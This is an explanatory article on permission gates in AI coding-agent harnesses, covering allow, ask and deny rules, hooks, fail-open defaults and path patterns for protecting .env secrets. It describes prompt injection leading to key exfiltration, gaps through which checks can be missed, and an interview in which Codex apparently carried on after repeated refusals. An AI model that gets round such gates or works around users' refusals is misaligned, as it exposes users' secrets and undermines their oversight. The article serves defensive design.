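# Permission gates for AI agents' tool calls: path rules, one-time approvals and the cost of false blocks

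## What a permission gate decides

A permission gate is the part of an AI agent's software that allows, refuses or holds an action before it runs. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by requesting actions and reading their results. The model produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling outside services, and returns the results to the model. OpenCode, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work. People run them on their own computers, where passwords and private keys are often stored in a folder near the code, so the harness needs a way to decide which requests to carry out.

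### One request, from the model to the file

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how an agent handles a user's request. The model receives the request along with descriptions of the tools it may use. It answers with text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. The harness executes the calls and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. In Anthropic's example of fixing failing tests, the model calls the shell tool to run the tests, receives three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again.

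Now suppose the test output mentions a missing key for the sign-in service, and the model's next tool call uses `Read` on the path `.env`. Many projects keep a file of that name in their top folder. It lists settings that the program loads when it starts, often including passwords and keys to outside services.

The gate acts at this moment, after the model has produced the request and before the harness opens the file. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on a harness of the same name, writes the gate as a function:

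D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T stands for the tools, A for their possible arguments, Σ for the current state of the run and P for the policy in force. In the login example, the tool is `Read` and the argument is `.env`. State and policy matter as much as the tool and argument, because the same read can get a different decision when the user has picked a stricter mode or a company has set rules for all its staff.

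Users write much of that policy as allow, ask and deny rules. If an allow rule covers `.env`, the harness opens the file without asking the user, and the model then reads the file's text as the tool result.

Under an ask rule, the harness holds the call until a person responds. According to Anthropic's documentation, answering Yes in Claude Code lets the call run. If the user answers No and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on. A No without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. OpenCode's *Permissions* lists three replies: allow once, allow always, or reject. Rejecting a request in OpenCode also rejects every other request waiting in the same session.

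A deny rule blocks the model from reading a file without prompting the user. The model receives an error instead of the file's text. *Claude Code permissions* gives this example: "Permission to read /path/to/.env has been denied." According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Users can also add a hook, which is their own program that the harness runs at a fixed point, in this case before each tool call. A hook can refuse the call, require the user's approval or let the call go ahead. If a hook and a rule conflict, an order of precedence determines which one applies.

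Harnesses have different defaults for the `.env` request, so a user who switches harnesses cannot assume that the file stays protected. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the model read files inside the project folder without approval, so it would open `.env` unless the user had written a rule or a hook against that. OpenCode asks before it reads a `.env` file but allows `.env.example`, the usual name for a template that lists the settings without their real values. For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a sample profile that denies access to `.env` files throughout the workspace.

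### Rules in the harness, instructions in the prompt

The user could also tell the agent never to read `.env`. That instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes the request less likely, but it doesn't change what the harness does if the model makes the request anyway. Anthropic likewise says that the prompt and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing notes that Claude Code loads in every session, shape what the model tries to do, while Claude Code enforces the permission rules.

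An instruction can fail even without an attacker. When a long session fills the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, Claude Code replaces older text with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost in the process. A deny rule is stored in a settings file outside the conversation, so summarizing the conversation cannot remove it.

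Security practitioners hold much the same view. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and want a policy engine to evaluate every tool call and refuse by default.

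Researchers' own designs are more mixed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Some have no known enforcement mechanism and rely on the agent's best-effort compliance. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically, either through checks that involve no AI or by asking the user to decide. The paper does not count a system as deterministic if a language model writes the enforcement code, because that model is itself unpredictable and open to manipulation.

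An instruction is still worth writing, because the gate need not refuse a request that the model never makes. But the harness can apply a file rule only when it recognises that a call touches the file. According to a University of Vermont guide, the built-in file tools and the shell reach the same files by separate routes, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore separate what an agent can touch, which the operating system should limit, from when it must ask, which approvals handle.

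### Why reading a file can do harm

Reading changes nothing on the disk, and people tend to treat it as safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A request to read `.env` is a request for read-only access to sensitive data, and a user who sees only the word "read" in the prompt may overlook that the data is sensitive.

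When an agent reads a file, the harness copies the file's text into the model's context. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the context goes there with the next request. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026) traces this path from the project folder to the external model server. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company normally keeps such data for 30 days, or for five years if a consumer has agreed to its use for model improvement. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript to the user's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default. Deleting the key from `.env` afterwards does not remove these copies, so the safe remedy is to replace the key.

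How harmful this is depends on the key and the contract. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) argues that development files may well hold live keys, because smaller services do not always offer a test mode. It also raises the possibility that a key could enter training data and later appear in a model's output. Under commercial terms, Anthropic does not train on customers' code or prompts unless the customer has opted in, so that risk mostly applies to consumer accounts with the sharing setting on. An organisation might reasonably accept the provider's temporary copy and worry more about what the agent does next.

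Once a key is in the context, the model can write it into the arguments of any later tool call, such as a shell command or a web address. According to another UT Austin lecture, a coding agent commonly sends data to the model provider, package registries, git remotes and issue trackers. Exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place where it should not go, can happen by accident, as when an agent pastes a full configuration into a public bug report.

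It can also happen through prompt injection, which is text in a file, page or message that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions. A model takes in its user's request and a web page as one stream of text, and Michael and Roesner describe the confusion of instructions with data as unavoidable in agents. In the login example, the planted text might be in a library's documentation that the agent looks up, and direct the agent to send its settings to an outside address.

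According to guidance reported by Help Net Security, the danger comes from combining three things in one agent: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them removes most of the risk. A coding agent can hardly work without documentation written by strangers, and it often needs the network to install packages, so access to `.env` is usually the easiest to give up. It is also the easiest to check, because the read is a single call that names the file. After the read, the gate would have to recognise the secret in every later call, whatever form it took.

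### False blocks and misses

A gate that refused everything would leak nothing and be useless. Judging a gate means counting its errors in both directions.

| | The gate lets the call run | The gate stops the call |
|---|---|---|
| **A call that should run** | Correct pass: the agent reads the login test's source code | False block: the gate refuses `.env.example`, which holds no secrets |
| **A call that should not run** | Miss: the agent reads `.env`, and a live key enters the context | Correct block: the gate refuses `.env`, and the agent works from `.env.example` |

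A false block is a false positive, and a miss is a false negative. "Should run" means that the user would want the call to run if they knew what the file held and what the task required. Whether a call should run can therefore change while the path stays the same. A `.env` file may contain only dummy values for a test database, and someone investigating a break-in may need the real file. An ask rule pauses the call until a person answers, so a prompt about a harmless file is a mild false block, and a prompt about a harmful call becomes a block or a miss depending on the answer.

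A miss can leak a key. A false block usually does less harm, but the harm adds up, and some false blocks lead to later misses.

The most obvious effect of a false block is that the task stops. This is most likely when nobody is there to help. Claude Code, for example, has a mode for unattended runs that refuses any tool call it would otherwise ask the user to approve. An agent that can't open a file it needs may then only be able to report why it didn't finish.

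When somebody is there, they have to answer a prompt. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues. Repeated prompts wear down attention. In their survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may well be higher.

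A blocked agent may also look for another way to do the task. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an automatic approver for coding agents that encourages this. When it blocks a call, it returns a reason and tells the agent to choose a safer alternative, not to retry the same operation in another form. An alternative can be the best available result when the block was correct, but after a false block it is wasted work, and the user may lose track of what the agent is doing. In the Salerno study, one interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests when the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind them.

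Reducing false blocks is partly a security measure, because a user who faces too many prompts may turn the gate off. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, and in 80 of those 105 the user had enabled automatic approval of all actions. According to the paper, these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, but the explanation is plausible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which too many prompts lead to reflexive approval and too few allow irreversible damage.

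According to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code still apply in the mode that skips permission prompts. Files under a deny rule therefore stay protected even when a user tired of prompts turns them off. Recent versions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions instead of the user.

Many permission rules go by file path because a path is quick to check, gives predictable results, and lets a person reading the rule see roughly what it covers. But a file's name doesn't reliably show what the file contains. A harmless template can be named like a secrets file, and a live key can sit in a file called `notes.txt`.

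## Writing the rules and the hook

A project with a `.env` file often also has files such as `.env.local` and `.env.production`, which hold real keys for different environments, and `.env.example`, a template that holds none. A user who wants to protect the real files but keep the template readable would naturally write one rule that refuses `.env.*`, meaning any file whose name starts with `.env.`, and another that allows `.env.example`. Both rules match the template, so the harness has to choose between them. Claude Code, OpenCode and the code editor Zed each do this differently, and the same two rules don't give the same result in all of them.

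### How harnesses settle conflicts between rules

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. According to Anthropic, a rule's specificity doesn't change this order. If a user denies every command of Amazon's `aws` tool but allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. An ask rule likewise overrides a more specific allow rule.

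Zed's *Tool Permissions* gives a longer order. A few built-in rules come first. They apply only to terminal commands and block the recursive deletion of critical folders such as the home directory. The user's patterns come next, again with deny checked before confirm (Zed's word for ask) and confirm before allow. If no pattern matches, Zed uses the default for that tool, or the global default if the tool has none. The global default is to ask unless the user has changed it.

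OpenCode treats the rules as an ordered list and applies the last one that matches, so a later allow overrides an earlier deny. It loads lower-priority configuration first, then the rules that all agents share, then the rules for a particular agent. A team can therefore forbid commits in general but let one agent ask for approval to make them.

Each method has a drawback. In Claude Code and Zed, someone who finds a deny rule knows that no allow rule overrides it, but exceptions are hard to write. In OpenCode, exceptions are easy to write, but a reader has to check all the rules after a given rule to know whether it still holds. A colleague who adds a broad allow at the end of the list can open the `.env` files without changing the line that protected them. The troubleshooting advice for Kilo, a coding agent with similar ordered rules, covers this mistake. It recommends looking for a later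 catch-all that also matches if a specific rule seems to have no effect.

Rule order matters even for OpenCode's own agents. The policy for its `explore` agent denies nearly everything and then allows reads. A rule that allows all reads would override the earlier rule to ask before reading `.env`, so the policy has to repeat that earlier rule.

OpenCode is stricter when one operation touches several files. When a patch changes `.env.example` and `.env.local`, OpenCode checks each file and refuses the whole patch if either is denied. If neither is denied but at least one needs a decision, it asks the user.

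All three systems also need a default for calls that no rule matches. A deny list "cannot block what it does not match", according to the UT Austin slides. OpenCode asks the user when no rule matches, but its default policy starts with a rule that allows everything, so in practice every call matches a rule. The slides suggest adding allow rules instead, one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and the user can say why skipping it is safe.

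### One exception, written three ways

In OpenCode the natural pair of rules works, provided that the exception comes last:

```json
"permissions": [
  { "action": "read", "resource": "*.env.*", "effect": "deny" },
  { "action": "read", "resource": "*.env.example", "effect": "allow" }
]
```

OpenCode refuses a request for `.env.local` because the deny rule is the last one that matches. Both rules match `.env.example`, but the allow rule comes later, so OpenCode allows the request. If the two lines were swapped, OpenCode would refuse access to the template too. Neither rule matches the plain `.env` file, which needs its own rule.

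OpenCode ships very similar rules as defaults, but version 1 denies `.env` reads and version 2 asks the user. A user who relies on the default should check which version is running.

Deny and ask differ most when nobody is watching. In OpenCode version 2, an unattended run rejects permission requests unless the user started it with the `--auto` flag, which grants each request once. An agent under the default rules could then read `.env` without anyone seeing a prompt, but explicit deny rules still apply. Users cannot copy custom rules between versions because version 2 uses `permissions` and `shell` where version 1 used `permission` and `bash`.

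In Claude Code an allow rule for `.env.example` has no effect as long as a deny rule matches the file. The exception has to go into the deny list itself:

```json
"permissions": {
  "deny": ["Read(.env.*)", "Read(!.env.example)"]
}
```

The exclamation mark exempts matching files from the deny patterns before it. Once no deny rule matches the template, Claude Code treats it like any other file in the project, which the agent can normally read without approval. The same notation works in a list of ask rules.

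Anthropic documents several limits on these exceptions:

- An exception that comes before the rule it should loosen does nothing.
- An exception cannot loosen a rule whose path starts with `/`, `~/` or `//`, because Claude Code reads the exception relative to the current folder.
- If a rule blocks a whole folder, an exception cannot reopen part of it. With `secrets/**` denied, `secrets/public` stays closed too. Moving the public files out of `secrets` solves this.
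- An exception reaches only rules from the same source, such as the same settings file.

The last limit can cause a false block that developers can't remove from their own settings. If a company denies `.env.*` for all its staff and forgets to exempt the template, the template stays blocked until an administrator adds the exception to the company's file.

Zed has no notation for exceptions, so the user has to narrow the deny pattern. Zed's own example for protecting sensitive files denies `\.env`, which matches those four characters anywhere in a path and therefore catches `.env.example` as well. An allow pattern for the template would lose to it. Zed's patterns use Rust's syntax for regular expressions, and the usual Rust library has no look-ahead, the feature with which one would normally write "anything except `example`". Listing the endings to block is simpler:

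```json
"always_deny": [
  { "pattern": "\\.env(\\.(local|development|production))?$" }
]
```

This pattern blocks `.env` and the three listed variants but not the template. It also wouldn't block a variant added later, such as `.env.staging`, because it names the dangerous files and leaves the rest to the other rules. The rules for OpenCode and Claude Code instead block unknown endings and name the one safe file. Zed's standard default would prompt the user before an edit to `.env.staging`, but if the user has set the default to allow, the edit would go through.

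Zed's example pattern belongs to the editing tool, so it keeps the agent from changing `.env` but not from reading it. Zed applies patterns to several tools, including those that edit, write, copy and delete files, but to none that read them. Zed warns that a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate work, and its settings include a checker where users can test a pattern before relying on it.

### Rules that users cannot override

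The person who wrote a deny rule can delete it. That is fine for a developer protecting their own keys, but an organisation may want rules that its staff cannot remove.

Administrators can deploy managed settings for Claude Code. No project file, user setting or command-line option can override a permission rule in these settings. Users can still add restrictions, because a deny rule at any level overrides allow rules at every other level. When a user opens a newly downloaded project, Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules at once, but applies its allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

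An administrator can also make managed settings the only source of permission rules. This stops users from adding allow rules, but Claude Code also ignores deny rules that individual projects have written, so the administrator should copy the useful ones over first. A separate setting restricts hooks in much the same way. According to Anthropic, users can't turn off managed hooks with the setting that disables all other hooks.

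In OpenCode, a later allow rule can override any deny rule, so firm denials need a separate mechanism, which OpenCode calls policies. A policy runs after the ordinary rules and the user's saved approvals, and it can only change an allow or an ask to a deny. An organisation's centrally managed policies override a project's configuration, so a repository can't allow what the organisation has forbidden. Policies also suit rules that should apply to every agent, because a custom subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) has its own permissions, which can be looser than the main agent's.

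Claude Code's deny rules have one important exception, for mods, which are plugins whose functions Claude Code runs inside its own process. A mod can answer permission checks after the hooks have run. Deny rules hold against mods by default if the computer has managed settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. Otherwise, Anthropic says, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked, so a developer on a personal account without managed settings has to trust the mod's author with every permission decision.

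### Building a hook

A deny rule compares a path with a pattern and returns a standard message. A hook is a program, so it can also write a log, look something up, or return a custom explanation for a refusal. In Claude Code, hooks that run before a tool call use the `PreToolUse` event. The user specifies which tools trigger the hook and which script it runs.

Suppose the agent wants to read `.env.local`. Claude Code starts the script and passes it a description of the call in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Shortened, it looks like this:

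```json
{
  "session_id": "7f3c",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Read",
  "tool_input": { "file_path": "/home/ana/shop/.env.local" }
}
```

The script has to find the tool's name and the path in this description. For the tools that read, edit and write files, `file_path` always holds an absolute path. Anthropic notes that Claude Code expands relative paths and `~` before it runs any hook, so writing a path in either form does not get it past the comparison. The search tools Grep and Glob put their location in `path` instead, and the notebook editor uses `notebook_path`. A script that looks only for `file_path` will find no path if someone later registers it for those tools.

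Next comes the comparison. The hooks guide from Anthropic includes a script named `protect-files.sh`, which guards files against edits. It has a list of three fragments, `.env`, `package-lock.json` and `.git/`, and it blocks the call if the path contains any of them. This is easy to read and catches the intended files. It also catches others:

- `.env.example` contains `.env`, so the agent cannot update the template when it adds a new setting.
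- `src/config.env.ts` might be ordinary source code, but it contains `.env` too.
- Some Python developers name the folder with their installed packages `.env`. The script blocks edits to everything inside it.
- A developer may keep working copies of a project under a folder such as `/home/ana/shop.git/`. Every absolute path in those copies contains `.git/`, so the script blocks every edit in the project.

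The last two cases arise because the script searches the whole path, including folders that have nothing to do with the file's purpose. On Windows, paths arrive with backslashes, so the fragment `.git/` never matches and edits inside the `.git` folder pass this check. Converting the backslashes to forward slashes before comparing fixes this.

The guide registers the script only for the Edit and Write tools, which fits its purpose but leaves reads alone. A version for the login example could cover Read as well, and compare only the file's name:

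```bash
#!/bin/bash
# guard-env.sh

refuse() { echo "$1" >&2; exit 2; }

input=$(cat)
path=$(jq -er '.tool_input.file_path | select(length > 0)' <<<"$input") ||
  refuse "guard-env found no file path in this call and refused it."

path=${path//\\//}     # convert Windows separators
name=${path##*/}       # keep the part after the last slash

case "$name" in
  .env.example)  verdict=pass ;;
  .env|.env.*)   verdict=deny ;;
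  *)             verdict=pass ;;
esac

jq -c --arg verdict "$verdict" \
  '{time: (now | todate), session: .session_id, tool: .tool_name,
    path: .tool_input.file_path, verdict: $verdict}' \
  <<<"$input" >> "$HOME/.claude/guard-env.log"

if [ "$verdict" = deny ]; then
  refuse "Rule env-files protects $name. Read .env.example for the setting names. If the task needs a real value, ask the user."
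fi
exit 0
```

The script uses `jq`, a small program for reading JSON, to extract the path. The `case` block tries its lines from top to bottom and stops at the first match, so the exception for the template has to come first. OpenCode uses the reverse order. Files in a folder named `shop.git` now pass, because the script no longer checks folder names. Writing good patterns for more kinds of secret file is a separate subject.

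The script reports its decision through its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, and Claude Code gives the model the script's error output as the reason. Code 0 lets the call continue through the ordinary rules and prompts without approving it.

A hook that needs more than these two answers can exit with 0 and print a JSON object instead. Inside an outer field named `hookSpecificOutput`, the object has a `permissionDecision` field, which can be `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, and a field for the reason. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores both fields without reporting an error if the script puts them at the top level. It also ignores the whole object if the user's shell prints a greeting before it, because it then treats the output as plain text. In either case the script has exited with 0 and the call continues, so exit code 2 is safer for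 a plain refusal.

The log entry records the time, session, tool, path and verdict. It leaves out the file's contents so that secrets aren't copied into the log. A log of shell commands needs more care, because a command can contain a password. The entry records only the hook's decision, so if the hook passes a call that a deny rule then blocks, the log still shows "pass". A second hook that runs after each successful call can record which reads went through.

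The script and its registration are part of the gate, so the agent should not be able to change them. Claude Code normally uses prompts to protect its `.claude` folder, which holds the project's hooks, but it skips them in the mode that bypasses permissions. A deny rule against editing the folder stops the agent's file tools from changing it even in that mode. The Anthropic guide also describes a hook that runs when a settings file changes during a session and can log the change or stop it from taking effect.

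### When the hook and the rules disagree

Mods aside, when a hook and a permission rule disagree, Claude Code applies the more restrictive of the two. If the hook exits with code 2, the call stops before Claude Code evaluates its permission rules, so an allow rule cannot override the block. If the hook returns `allow`, it skips only a prompt that no rule requires. A matching deny rule still blocks the call, and a matching ask rule still prompts the user.

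A hook cannot allow `.env.example` if a deny rule covers the file. Anyone who uses both has to write the exception in both places or handle the `.env` variants only in the hook.

Several hooks can run for the same call. Claude Code starts them in parallel, waits for all of them and applies the most restrictive result. If one hook blocks the call, the others still run, so a separate logging hook still writes its entry, and side effects such as sending a notification still happen.

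A hook's refusal holds in every permission mode, including the one that skips all prompts. Anthropic describes a common arrangement that relies on this, in which the user allows all shell commands and a hook rejects a few. This is convenient, but a command that should be rejected will run if the hook doesn't recognise it.

Another reason to keep a deny rule underneath the hook is that a deny rule for reading a file also applies when a user mentions the file in a message with `@`. Claude Code inserts the mentioned file's text without a tool call, so no `PreToolUse` hook runs.

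### When the hook fails

A hook can fail in ways a rule can't. Someone may mistype the path to the script, or the script may crash on an unusual file name or wait for a server that doesn't answer. By default Claude Code fails open in these cases, so the call continues as if there were no hook. Since version 2.1.295, a user can set `onFailure` to `block` for an individual hook to make it fail closed. The table is based on Anthropic's current hooks reference.

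| What happens before the tool call | Default | With `onFailure` set to `block` |
|---|---|---|
| The script exits with 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script exits with 1 and prints nothing | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script does not exist | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script exceeds its time limit | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
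| The hook is a web service, and it returns an error status | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script finds no path and exits with 0 | The call continues | The call continues |

"Continues" means that the call goes on to the ordinary rules and prompts, so a deny rule for the same file still applies.

A programmer might mistakenly use exit code 1 to block a call, because Unix programs conventionally return 1 to report failure. In Claude Code, exit code 1 puts an error notice in the transcript and the agent carries on. A similar mistake is easy to make when the hook is a web service. A server normally rejects a request with a status such as 403 ("forbidden"), but by default Claude Code treats this as a fault in the hook and lets the call continue. To refuse a call, the server has to report success and put the refusal in the body of its response.

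`onFailure` cannot cover the case in the table's last row. When the path is missing, the guide's `protect-files.sh` checks an empty string for the protected fragments, finds none, and exits with 0. The same happens on a computer without `jq`. Claude Code treats this as a normal run that found no reason to block the call, and the user sees no error. `guard-env.sh` avoids this by exiting with 2 whenever it cannot extract a path, but it would also block every call from a tool that keeps its path in another field.

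The defaults can also differ between computers. On Windows without Git Bash, a program that supplies a Unix-style shell, a failing hook can block the call even when the user has not set `onFailure`. A team whose computers are set up differently should set the option explicitly so that the script behaves the same way on all of them.

Like Claude Code, the coding agent Command Code fails open. According to its *Hooks Reference*, exit code 2 skips the tool and any other nonzero code lets it run. There are reasonable grounds for this. Many hooks format code or send notifications, and a broken formatter should not stop all work. Users also write hooks themselves, often quickly, so hooks will break more often than the harness does. If every broken hook blocked the agent, some users would remove their hooks.

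These reasons are much weaker for a hook that guards secrets, so it makes sense for a formatter to fail open but for a guard to fail closed. If the guard fails closed, the agent stops until somebody repairs the hook, perhaps within minutes. If it fails open, the first sign of the failure may be a key in the model's context. The transcript shows a notice after a crash, but a user who has left the agent unattended may not see it in time.

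Failing closed is easier to live with if the hook's scope is small. The following registration runs the guard only for three file tools, so a broken script does not block shell commands or web searches:

```json
"PreToolUse": [{
  "matcher": "Read|Edit|Write",
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/guard-env.sh",
    "args": [],
    "timeout": 5,
    "onFailure": "block"
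  }]
}]
```

Scripts have a default time limit of ten minutes, so without a shorter one, a stalled guard would hold up the agent for that long before Claude Code blocked the call. Five seconds is ample for a script that compares one name.

If someone is present, a script that runs into a problem can also return `ask` and leave the decision to them. They have to answer a prompt, but the task isn't lost. In unattended runs there is nobody to ask, so the harness needs a rule for doubtful calls in advance. Docker's agent has a "restricted" mode for such runs. It runs shell commands it classifies as safe and denies destructive and unknown ones without asking, unless the user's own rules override this.

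A guard needs testing before anyone relies on it. The developer can pipe a sample call into the script and check the exit code. For `guard-env.sh`, a path ending in `.env.local` should give 2, a path ending in `.env.example` should give 0, and a call with no path should give 2. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu lists the registered hooks, which helps the developer catch the common mistake of writing a working script that Claude Code never runs. The developer can also temporarily rename the script and ask the agent to read a harmless file. If the call goes through, the hook is failing open.

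### Refusals that help the agent replan

When a hook blocks a call, the model receives the script's message in place of the file, and what the agent does next depends partly on that message. Suppose the agent is still looking for the sign-in service's missing key, and the hook returns only "Blocked". That message doesn't indicate whether the block applies to this file, this folder or all reads. The agent may try `.env.production` and then `.env.development` and be blocked each time, or it may give up on a task it could have finished.

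The message in `guard-env.sh` names the rule and the protected file, and points to `.env.example`. The agent can open the template, find that the service requires a setting called, say, `AUTH_KEY`, and check whether the code uses the same name. If the names differ, it can fix the test without seeing a key. If they match, it can report that the real file probably lacks a value and ask the user to add one. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* also returns a reason and a request for a safer alternative. The hook's message can name that alternative because the hook's author already knows what it is.

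This benefit is plausible, but it depends on the model. A message cannot force an agent to choose the suggested file, so the hook has to refuse the next attempt as strictly as the first. The message needs to name what the rule protects, but it should not weaken the gate by revealing routes the rule fails to cover. It should never include any of the file's contents, since the message enters the model's context.

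Plain statements about the project, such as "Rule env-files protects .env.local", work better than commands such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE: stop all file access". Anthropic gives this advice for other text that hooks add to the conversation, because wording that looks like a system command from outside can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection. The model may then report the text to the user instead of acting on it.

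The harness also affects how much of the message reaches the agent. If a hook gives no reason in JSON, Command Code uses only the first line of the script's error output, so the rule and the alternative should both fit on that line. In Claude Code, a hook can use a second model instead of a script to make the decision. If that model refuses, the agent's turn ends by default and the user sees the reason as a warning. The agent can replan only if the user has set `continueOnBlock`.

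A named rule also helps the person who maintains the gate. If the agent reports that `env-files` stopped it from reading a harmless file, the maintainer can immediately find the line that needs an exception. With a bare "permission denied", they would first have to find out whether a user rule, a company rule or one of several hooks blocked the call.

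## Writing path patterns that block the right files

After finding the line that blocked a harmless file, the maintainer has to rewrite its pattern to allow that file while still blocking the secret ones. A path pattern is text that the harness compares with a file's path. Small details, such as a dot without a backslash or a missing `$` at the end, can change what it matches. Matching rules also differ between harnesses, so a pattern that protects `.env` in one may do nothing in another.

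### Ways to compare a path with a pattern

The simplest method is literal comparison, in which every character stands for itself. A program can check whether the whole path equals a given string or, as `protect-files.sh` does, whether the path contains it. A rule that requires equality never blocks a file that the rule's author didn't name, but it misses every backup copy and every new file of secrets.

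A glob is a pattern with wildcards. In `*.pem` the asterisk stands for any run of characters, so the pattern matches names that end in `.pem`. A question mark stands for exactly one character. A glob usually has to match the whole path. The parts of a path between slashes are its segments (`certs/server.pem` has two). Globs differ in whether an asterisk can match the slash between segments.

Gitignore patterns are globs with extra rules about folders. They come from Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, where developers list files in `.gitignore` to keep them out of the project's history. According to Git's manual, an asterisk matches anything except a slash, while two asterisks can match across slashes. A pattern with a slash at the beginning or in the middle is matched relative to the folder containing the `.gitignore` file, while a pattern without one can match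 at any depth below that folder. In the manual's example, `doc/frotz/` matches the folder `doc/frotz` but not `a/doc/frotz`, while `frotz/` matches both.

Regular expressions are more powerful and easier to get wrong. According to docs.rs' *Crate regex*, the documentation for Rust's usual regex library, a search can match anywhere in the text unless the pattern is anchored with `^` for the start or `$` for the end. A plain dot matches any single character, so a literal dot has to be written as `\.`. JSON also uses the backslash as an escape character, so the pattern `\.` appears as `\\.` in JSON settings files.

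| Symbol | OpenCode | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | Any characters, including `/` | Any characters within one segment | The preceding item, any number of times or not at all |
| `**` | The same as `*` | Any characters, across folders | Invalid at the start of a pattern |
| `?` | Exactly one character | Exactly one character other than `/` | The preceding item, once or not at all |
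| `.` | A dot | A dot | Any one character |
| `^` and `$` | Ordinary characters | Ordinary characters | The start and the end of the path |

Upper and lower case matter too. Zed ignores case unless the user turns that off, and OpenCode ignores it only on Windows. Windows and macOS normally treat `.env` and `.ENV` as one file, while Linux treats them as two. Ignoring case is safer for a deny rule, because few projects have a harmless file whose name differs from a secret one only in its capitals. `guard-env.sh` distinguishes case, so on a Mac it needs an extra line to convert the name to lower case before comparing it.

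Rust's library lacks look-ahead because nobody knows how to implement it efficiently. Leaving it out lets the library guarantee that a search takes at most O(m × n) time, where m is the size of the pattern and n the length of the text. Most other regular-expression engines lack this guarantee, and some combinations of pattern and path can make them run for a very long time. A hook with short, simple patterns is unlikely to exceed its time limit this way, and setting `onFailure` to `block` blocks the call if it does.

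### How one text matches different files

People who switch harnesses will probably want to copy their rules over. The table shows three strings, each used as a deny rule for reads in OpenCode and Claude Code and as a pattern for Zed's editing tool.

| Pattern | File | OpenCode | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `secrets.json` | `secrets.json` | Match | Match | Match |
| `secrets.json` | `api/secrets.json` | No match | Match | Match |
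| `secrets.json` | `docs/secrets-json.md` | No match | No match | Match |
| `config/*.yml` | `config/production.yml` | Match | Match | No match |
| `config/*.yml` | `config/eu/production.yml` | Match | No match | No match |
| `config/*.yml` | `config.yml` | No match | No match | Match |
| `**/.env` | `.env` | No match | Match | Invalid pattern |

Zed's result for `config/*.yml` is probably the most surprising. As a regular expression, the pattern means `config`, then zero or more slashes, then any one character, then `yml`, so it blocks `config.yml` but lets `config/production.yml` through. The pattern is valid, so the user gets no warning. A correct version is `(^|/)config/[^/]*\.yml$`, where `[^/]` means any character except a slash.

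OpenCode compares a pattern with the file's whole path from the project folder, so `secrets.json` protects only the file at the top level. The rule `**/.env` misses a top-level `.env` file because it requires a slash before the name, and that file's path has none. OpenCode's default rules start with an asterisk and no slash, so they work at every depth. One of them, `*.env.*`, also matches `src/config.env.ts`, so by default OpenCode asks before reading that ordinary source file.

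OpenCode matches rules against the absolute path for files outside the project. A rule for `.ssh/*` doesn't match `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, but `~/.ssh/*` does, because OpenCode replaces the `~` with the user's home folder when it loads the rules.

The wide asterisk also affects allow rules. An example in OpenCode's documentation allows edits to `packages/docs/*.mdx`, which covers the pages in that folder and in every subfolder. A reader used to gitignore would expect it to cover only the pages directly in that folder.

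Claude Code's path rules use gitignore syntax and add their own starting points for paths. Anthropic warns that a path like `/Users/alice/file` is not absolute in a rule, because a single leading slash refers to a folder that depends on where the rule is stored.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` | Every `.env` in the current folder and below |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` in the project's settings | The `secrets` folder at the top of the project |
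| `Read(/secrets/**)` in the user's own settings | `~/.claude/secrets`, and no project's `secrets` folder |
| `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | The `.ssh` folder in the user's home folder |
| `Read(//**/.env)` | Every `.env` on the computer |

A developer who writes the third rule to protect all their projects has protected none of them. The last rule does reach across projects.

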